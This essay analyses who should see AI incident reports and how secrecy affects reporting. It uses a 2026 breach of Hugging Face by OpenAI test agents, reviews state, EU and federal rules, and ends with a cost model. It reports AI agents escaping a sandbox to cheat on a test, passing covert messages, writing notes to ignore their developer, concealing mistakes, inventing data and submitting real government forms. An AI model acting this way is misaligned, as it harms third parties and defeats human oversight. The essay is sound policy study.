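# Who should see AI incident reports, and what secrecy costs or buys

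## What incident reports and risk assessments contain, and who might see them

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its operator had set. A risk assessment is a developer's written judgment of the harm its models could cause. Laws in the European Union and some American states require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to send some of these documents to a public agency. Developers publish others by choice. There is much less agreement about who else should read them. After a breach in July 2026, nearly every possible reader wanted facts that only one company held.

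### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. The test ran in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's August technical report dates the break-in to July 11 through July 13.

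Hugging Face was the first to know about an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous agent system, but it had only some of the facts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer's data, and it did not know which model had powered the agents or whose agents they were.

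The agents were OpenAI's, but the company did not know about the break-in. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company's evidence was much less informative without the other's. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

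The public now had two accounts, and they fitted together badly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not said what data the agents reached or how long they had access before anyone noticed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, collected the questions that remained open. Among them:

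- How hard was the sandbox to escape, and had OpenAI secured it adequately?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How far did these models differ from the ones the public uses?
- How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how long did detection and containment take?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- How quickly did OpenAI warn the organizations affected?
- Was any of the harm still going on, and on what terms would the models go back into use?

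By July 29, Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published more about the incident, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still could not establish exactly when OpenAI had realized that its models were to blame. OpenAI had disclosed that the agents entered accounts on four outside services, but had not named the services.

The August report answered several of these questions, including the one about earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, staff traced an alert to a test of the same kind, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline, and testing resumed on July 7 with new restrictions. The events that led to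 the breach began the next day. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Hugging Face could not have reported this history because all the warnings arose inside OpenAI.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was, or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Much of what the public learned came from companies that chose to publish. Californian officials said that the breach fell below their state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving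 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, though OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

### An account of the past and a judgment about the future

An incident report covers what happened, what caused it, how somebody noticed and what the company did next. Reports can vary enormously in length. Existing state laws, on Arnold and Llerena's reading, require little more than the date and a brief summary, whereas OpenAI's technical report runs to more than thirty pages. A fuller report is more useful but also more dangerous to its author. It records decisions by identifiable people, such as the advice on June 27 to let the test continue, which a plaintiff's lawyer would want to see first. It can expose third parties, which is presumably why OpenAI's report calls one affected service only "Organization 1." It may also describe an attack method that still works somewhere.

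A risk assessment deals with things that have not happened, and it is sensitive in a different way from an incident report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a scale with four steps. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to do harm, such as a model's skill at breaking into networks. A situation is a hazard in an environment where it could do harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. Incident reports cover the last two steps, while risk assessments mostly cover the first two. A risk assessment may therefore list weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, in models that nobody outside the company has used. If one of its predictions comes true, the assessment becomes evidence that the company foresaw the harm.

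Where something falls on the scale also affects how well secrecy can hide it. A harm event usually leaves traces with somebody else, as this one did at Hugging Face. Wei and Heim note that a hazard that has caused no trouble comes to light only through tests and similar probing. For an unreleased model, the developer may be the only party able to run those tests, and if it stays silent, there is no victim to speak up. Unlike an incident, a risk assessment exists only if the company does the work. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by assessing less.

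In practice, incident reports inform risk assessments. The breach took place during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind risk assessments rely on, and OpenAI said it would put its findings through its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal procedure for judging such risks.

### What "confidential" can mean

People who argue about whether reports should be confidential often mean different things by the word. The American model they cite most is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of hazards and mistakes from pilots and other aviation workers. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and de-identifies reports by removing names and other identifying details. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone. People call this whole arrangement "confidential", although each part could exist without the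 others. The table separates the protections people most often conflate.

| Protection | Whom it blocks, and from what | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Everyone, including the receiving agency, from learning who sent the report | Use of the contents; follow-up questions become difficult or impossible |
| Secret name (a confidential report) | Everyone but the recipient from learning who sent it | Follow-up by the recipient; release of a de-identified version |
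| Secret contents | Outsiders from learning what happened, even if they know who reported | Action by the recipient |
| Public-records exemption | Citizens and journalists from obtaining the document on request | Use by the agency; transfer to other agencies, unless another rule forbids it |
| Legal privilege | Litigants from using the document in court | Proof of the same facts from other evidence |
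| Immunity from punishment (a safe harbor) | An authority from imposing a given penalty on those who report on set terms | Full knowledge for everyone; private lawsuits, unless the promise covers them |
| Redaction | Readers of the released version from seeing certain passages | Reading of the rest; full access for whoever holds the original |

The public can know who filed an incident report without knowing what it contains. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the incident but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the report arrived "without undue delay," as the EU's AI Act requires.

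Anonymity suits people better than companies. Wei and Heim found that mandatory systems for company reports mostly let the recipient know who is reporting, and that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make investigation impossible. Anonymity might not work at all among frontier developers, because there are few of them and a description of a distinctive event could reveal the sender. Wei and Heim put anonymous and de-identified reports in a single category, but someone may still be able to question the sender of a de-identified report.

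Immunity restricts what an authority may do with a fact, even one that is public. Unlike the other protections, it keeps nothing secret. The Commission's guidance on serious incidents offers a weaker protection. Under it, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but this does not by itself guarantee that the facts in the report will go unpunished.

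It matters a good deal whether readers can tell that something has been redacted, because a reader who knows where the gap is can at least ask about it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood account except the general terms of the engagement. But the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any unmarked redactions that were important to their conclusions. They marked one gap, about how the main model was trained and used.

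### The possible readers

Seven audiences have some claim to this information, and they need different parts of it.

The agency that receives a report has to judge whether the company understood the failure and is fixing it. Wei and Heim observe that those who report tend to place more trust in bodies without regulatory power, so it matters whether the agency can also impose penalties. Other agencies may be better placed to act. Hugging Face, for example, went to law enforcement, and a state office that learns of a national security threat can do little about it alone. But Arnold and Llerena find that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about models that companies use internally.

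Affected organizations need information quickly more than they need a full explanation. On July 20 the useful facts were a few credentials and a server name. The maker of the software that the agents had exploited needed technical details to fix its flaws, and the owners of the accounts that the agents had entered needed to know that they were affected.

Rival developers run similar tests and may have the same weaknesses. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement and argues that it quickly loses value if members fear that sharing will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. The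 Forum has an interest in that conclusion because its members would face the penalties.

Researchers want raw records, such as the roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity that the METR and Redwood team worked from, which held far more than any summary could convey. Courts want evidence and can compel companies to produce it. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company refused to detail "the full universe of incidents" it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI describes its response to the Hugging Face breach as "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

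Most schemes put the public last, even though it can contribute. Academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly raised many of the questions listed above. Arnold and Llerena think this public questioning will substantially improve any further investigation.

Wei and Heim distinguish three ways information reaches these readers. Reporting is one-way, typically from one party to one recipient. Sharing goes in several directions among trusted parties. Disclosure goes from one party to many. A law can therefore require reporting but forbid disclosure, or allow disclosure to those affected but not to rivals.

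### Learning and accountability

Reports serve two purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means that companies and others change their products and procedures so that a failure does not recur. Accountability means that somebody answers for the harm, through penalties or compulsory corrections. Accountability can also prevent harm, because the prospect of a penalty may deter carelessness.

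Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven features: its goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. They conclude that one system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that such systems are rare in practice because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, people will report few of their own mistakes to a voluntary system run by the agency that fines them. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both may need several systems, each with one goal.

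The reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence that few systems serve both learning and accountability is weaker than it sounds. Wei and Heim treat the two goals as mutually exclusive, so no system in their table could have counted as serving both, and they concede in a footnote that real systems may not divide so neatly. Their claim that such systems are rare relies on earlier literature. Some entries in their table also fit its categories poorly. Two voluntary aviation programs are listed as learning systems, although a report to them can lead to regulatory action. The table puts nuclear operators' compulsory reports under accountability, but these lead to public disclosure, from which anyone may learn.

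On June 27 the advice was not to stop the test. Another developer could learn from that advice without knowing which company gave it. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would need the name, but could keep it from the public. A promise of immunity would let everyone know everything but give up the penalty. A privilege rule might leave the regulator's powers intact but make an injured company's lawsuit harder to prove. Each protection gives up something different, and a general case for secrecy or openness overlooks those differences. A narrower question for the evidence is what each protection achieves against each audience.

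## What current rules let each party see

No U.S. federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found only general rules that an AI incident might trigger through its consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it decides the incident is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If a model does something alarming in a test and no such consequence follows, the company may have no clear duty to disclose it.

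California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules specifically for AI developers, and in October 2026 the White House and three federal agencies added their own requests. These rules and requests differ on who may read a report, and at least as much on which events should be reported.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The 15-day report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened,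 and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of its model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The Office or the state's attorney general may then pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. None of these recipients has a right to a report, and the list does not include other developers or the organizations that an incident harmed.

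Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could presumably have filed one in July. The Office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. SB 53 exempts both kinds from the California Public Records Act, so nobody can obtain them through a records request. California's constitution requires lawmakers who restrict access to official documents to make findings about the interest they are protecting, and the Legislature did so, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the bill's official digest. The exemption is narrower than a legal privilege, because nothing in the reporting section stops a litigant from asking a court for the company's own copy.

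From January 1, 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Risk assessments have different rules, which depend on where the company uses the model. According to Merken and Scarcella, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, along with the assessments themselves. For models used internally, however, the developer sends the Office only a confidential summary, and the Office must restrict access to staff with a "specific need to know." The public therefore learns least about these internal models, which outsiders also cannot test.

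It is unclear whether other officials can see these summaries. The clause that lets the Office share documents mentions incident reports and employee reports but not internal-use assessments. That omission could mean that sharing the assessments is prohibited, or only that the clause does not address it. The need-to-know rule applies to "any reports related to internal use," which can include incident reports. A report on a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, would seem to fall under both the need-to-know rule and the clause that permits sharing.

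Certain employees can report separately, without depending on the company's judgment of whether an incident qualifies. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, a developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. CalMatters' digest does not list journalists among the protected recipients, and the employee reports are also exempt from records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, but the Legislature removed that requirement.

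Another clause could reduce what California itself learns. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting section, even if the federal standard requires no report to California. The state could still penalize a developer that broke the federal standard, but it might no longer receive the reports that would reveal a violation.

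### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

All of these access rules depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts under these three categories only if it causes such harm. The officials' conclusion is therefore easy to understand, since nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

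The fourth category requires no injury, but it sets several conditions at once. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena take the conditions in turn:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen information, which one could call deceptive. One could also say that they used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
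- **The test.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and apparently did not contemplate an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably satisfied.
- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to satisfy. Skill at hacking without human help does make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and it is a long way from the mass casualties that the statute has in mind.

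Arnold and Llerena's wider objection is that the definition gets the order of events wrong. Someone usually has to investigate before anyone can know whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to greater danger, and reports exist to start such investigations. If a law requires reports only after mass harm, officials will also learn little new from them. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure. Because current laws require so little in each report, they argue, a much wider set of events could trigger one, and lawmakers could reserve the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures.

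I find no good answer to the point about order, at least for a first notice. A developer first judges whether its own incident qualifies, and if it decides not to report, the state may never get the chance to disagree. California officials could consider the Hugging Face breach because the companies had already announced it.

The narrow definition also weakens the yearly summary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta judged in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no breakout had yet clearly met the threshold. If that holds, the first summary may have very few incidents to aggregate, whatever its rules on anonymity.

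### Attempts to change the California law

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. After the breach, Pho reports, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request as the first from a major AI developer to change the law.

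OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the events of July 5, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved. It also might not cover two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, because neither required the model to break into anything. In one, a model submitted visa applications to a live government website, and in the other a model sent a false tip to the police. The request, as Constantin reports it, would also widen what companies have to watch for without letting anyone new see the results.

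California has been slow to act on it. In late October, lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). A month later, Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Arnold and Llerena found that the laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An event like the Hugging Face breach would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states about whether it meets the definition, and the shorter deadline would not apply if it didn't.

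Faster reporting may not be better, even for events that qualify. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for a small number of severe incidents that need an immediate response. For something like the Hugging Face breach, they would accept a slower, fuller report so that the company could first focus on containing the damage. When reporting quickly would interfere with containment, they suggest sending a bare notice at once and the details later.

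Arnold and Llerena also object to the limits that some states put on sharing internal-use assessments. They find these limits confusing because such assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. Most of the work is done once a company has written and submitted an assessment, but society gets little benefit from that work if the document then stays in "a state agency in Illinois," as they put it.

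The argument for sharing with federal security agencies is strong. It does not show that wider sharing would be harmless, and Arnold and Llerena do not suggest that it would be. They want any new sharing to come with clear confidentiality rules, partly to reassure companies about their intellectual property. A restriction that named the permitted recipients would meet both concerns better than one that left officials to guess who they were.

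### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death, and fifteen after other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

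The reporting threshold is disputed here as well. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face breach arguably involved none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach anyway. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

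California differs on this point. SB 53's reporting section requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not expressly let the Office demand a better one. With that power, a thin first report would matter much less because the Office could ask for the missing information.

Outsiders see little of what the AI Office receives. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, especially trade secrets and intellectual property. They can still share information with one another and issue warnings, so an official could in principle alert other companies to a flaw without releasing the report that revealed it. In practice, the public may not get even basic details. The Commission refused, for example, to say when OpenAI filed its report on the hijacked German wiki.

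The Code treats risk assessments similarly. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of society. They publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

A less familiar provision, Article 78(5), lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with authorities in other countries under agreements that protect it. Arnold and Llerena point out that American officials could use such an agreement to learn from Europe about incidents at American companies. This route is indirect, but under current rules it might be more reliable than seeking the information within the United States.

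### The federal demand and the voluntary practices

Federal officials began to ask for reports of their own in October 2026, after an incident at Anthropic. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. It prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported. ("Super intelligence," or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.)

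The task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No new rule backed the warning, and members discussed no new laws or regulations at the task force's first formal meeting on October 15. They put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the technology, so an answer is due around February 12, 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

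A day later, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published much more detailed guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. Under the last three, which concern access, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Of the government regimes described here, only this one makes affected organizations an audience in their own right.

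Its definition is also far wider than the states'. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction from anyone, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. Hoefer notes that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attack in which an outsider manipulates the model does not count, since somebody did instruct the agent. The guidance also covers near misses, in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur. Developers can report both to the three agencies through channels that the guidance sets out.

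The Hugging Face breach, the takeover of OpenAI's internal system on July 5 and the visa applications all fit this definition. Federal agencies therefore now ask companies to report voluntarily the events that American states do not require them to report. The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze root causes and write after-action reports. These steps would produce a far better record than California's short statement, but a company can decline to follow any of the guidance.

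Much about the federal channels remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, covers a workshop the institute held in May with more than 400 participants, and lists the sharing of incident information among the areas for further work. The task force met again on November 12 and discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents, as well as ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes these as possible approaches and reports that no new rule or legal protection was adopted.

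Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, goes further and says the task force is advising agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The post gives two different dates for the meeting, so I would not rely on it for the details. Even if it is right, advice to federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or an injured company from suing.

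The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes companies to share signs of cyber threats, and defenses against them, with one another and with the federal government. It also shields specified kinds of sharing from liability. The law expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Some facts from the Hugging Face breach, such as the software flaws that the agents exploited, would have fit the law's terms. It is less clear that an account of why the agents misbehaved would qualify.

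Congress has considered stronger duties. One bill would expand what companies must report to include dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella quote its sponsor as calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill." Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking precautions against harm, even before anything has gone wrong.

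Federal prosecutors are one audience that companies currently cannot refuse. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department issued guidance on December 3 that disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI but promises to investigate and prosecute misconduct. Companies should have controls that detect problems quickly and be ready to answer prosecutors' questions about them. If a company writes a thorough after-action report, as another part of the government recommends, it may later have to explain that report to prosecutors.

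### What companies disclose by choice

OpenAI has gone furthest in writing down when it will publish. On September 16 it disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025, and announced a procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes what the models did. An unreleased model wrote itself notes saying to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. During the training of another, models aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. One model searched public code for leaked credentials, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking the user and, in separate cases, passed messages or files to one another through channels they were not supposed to use.

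Several of these episodes involve concealment, so they come closer to meeting the deception condition in the state laws than the Hugging Face breach did. None of them clearly shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most look minor individually, but reports of them would be useful to a system for learning from incidents, and SB 53 is unlikely to capture them.

Under OpenAI's procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. A case that is ready for disclosure should reach the public within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline. The company may issue an early notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An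 employee whose request for disclosure fails can take the matter to senior leadership.

The arrangement is better than having no deadlines, and it covers events that no law clearly covers. Its weak point is the slow track. Taking longer is reasonable when another company's security is at stake, because publishing too early could expose a flaw that company has not fixed, but in these cases somebody outside OpenAI has already been harmed. OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to OpenAI.

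Fischer and Presta describe two recent cases and conclude that companies now decide how, when and what to report. In one, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the other, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

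Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and it notified the department in early October. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have started until late September, so it would not have prevented most of the delay.

The table compares what each audience can expect to see when an incident meets a regime's definition. For the state laws, it gives California's terms unless it names another state.

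| Audience | State laws | EU AI Act and Code | Federal practices (voluntary) | OpenAI's policy (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that receives reports | A short report within 15 days, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | A report "without undue delay," within 2 to 15 days under the Code; risk reports on models | Notice of incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA | Nothing beyond what the public gets |
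| Other officials | Incident and employee reports, at the discretion of the Office or the attorney general; no express power to share internal-use summaries | National authorities where appropriate; foreign authorities under a confidentiality agreement | No binding rule | Nothing beyond what the public gets |
| Affected organizations | No duty to tell them under SB 53's reporting section; data-breach laws may apply | No duty to tell them under Article 55; authorities may issue warnings | Developers should coordinate with them | Publication on a slower track, with no fixed deadline |
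| Other developers, researchers and the public | Published safety frameworks and some risk assessments; no incident reports; a yearly anonymized summary for the Legislature and governor from 2027 | Summaries of risk reports where necessary; official warnings; no right to incident reports | Developers should share information publicly | Publication within 6 or 12 business days in simpler cases |

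## How secrecy affects the decision to report

Most of the rules and policies described so far depend on a developer deciding to disclose an incident. If nobody else knows about the incident, the developer can stay silent. The case for confidential reports depends on a claim about how companies make that choice, and a small model makes the claim precise enough to check.

### One company and one hidden incident

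Suppose the company would lose an amount L if the incident became fully public, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. If it reports, it expects to lose a share c of L. A fully public report has c = 1. A confidential report has a smaller c, because fewer people learn what happened or because those who learn can do less about it. If the company conceals the incident, it surfaces anyway with probability q, and the company then loses all of L and pays a fine F for the concealment. With no other benefit from reporting, a company that cares only about expected costs will report if

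cL ≤ q(L + F).

With invented figures of $50 million for L, $1 million for F and 0.1 for q, a public report costs the company $50 million. Silence has an expected cost of 0.1 × $51 million, or $5.1 million, of which the fine contributes only $100,000, so the company hides the incident. A confidential report with c = 0.05 has an expected cost of $2.5 million, so the company reports. To get a public report from this company, a government would have to raise q to about 0.98 or raise the fine to $450 million, nine times the loss.

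The company will still hide some incidents even if reports are confidential. At c = 0.05, it reports only if q is at least about 0.05. Hiding an incident with a 2% chance of surfacing has an expected cost of $1.02 million, which is less than the cost of a confidential report. Alarming behavior by an unreleased model, with no victim outside the company, is probably among the incidents that would stay hidden.

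The example also makes the generous assumption that no victim or journalist will uncover an incident after the company has reported it in confidence. Suppose instead that they could, that the report brings secrecy and nothing else, and that c is the chance that it leaks. The company then faces a 5% risk of a leak and, if there is no leak, the same 10% risk of discovery as before. Reporting costs $7.25 million in expectation against $5.1 million for silence, so the company hides the incident after all. It would report only if the fine were at least $22.5 million. At low fines, secrecy encourages reporting only if a company that reported fares better when the incident becomes public than one that did not. A safe harbor could achieve that, and so could a public that is more forgiving of companies that report.

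Reporting may also have benefits, which are subtracted from the left side of the inequality. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers who contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. For the incident with a 2% chance of surfacing, access worth about $1.5 million would be enough to favor a confidential report. For the public report in the first example, access would have to be worth $44.9 million. Companies also have to believe in the benefit. When American railroads were offered a confidential scheme modeled on the aviation system, 23 of 800 companies joined, and Wei and Heim say some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

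### The motive to prevent incidents

Preventing an incident saves the company whatever the incident would have cost it. In the first example, the company hides its incidents under the public-report rule and expects each to cost $5.1 million. Under the confidential rule, it reports them and expects each to cost $2.5 million. Suppose a $4 million precaution is certain to prevent one such incident. The company would buy it under the public rule but not under the confidential one, so the government would gain a report of an incident that the public rule would have prevented.

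How much secrecy weakens prevention depends on how easily companies could otherwise hide incidents. If concealment were nearly impossible, the confidential rule would cut the company's cost per incident from about $50 million to $2.5 million. Secrecy therefore harms prevention most where it is least needed to obtain reports. Companies may also take too little care to begin with. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI supply chain and finds that the company providing the underlying model may underinvest in safety because it does not capture the full value of that safety to others.

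*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how an authority can obtain reports without weakening deterrence. In its model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. The authority examines each person with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it catches. Someone who confesses pays a smaller sanction r and escapes examination. People confess if r ≤ ps, which is the inequality above with r in place of cL, p in place of q, and s in place of L + F. If the authority sets r equal to ps, or slightly below it, committing the act costs as much as it did before anyone could confess, so the same people commit it. But the authority no longer spends money examining those who confess, and they no longer risk a much larger penalty.

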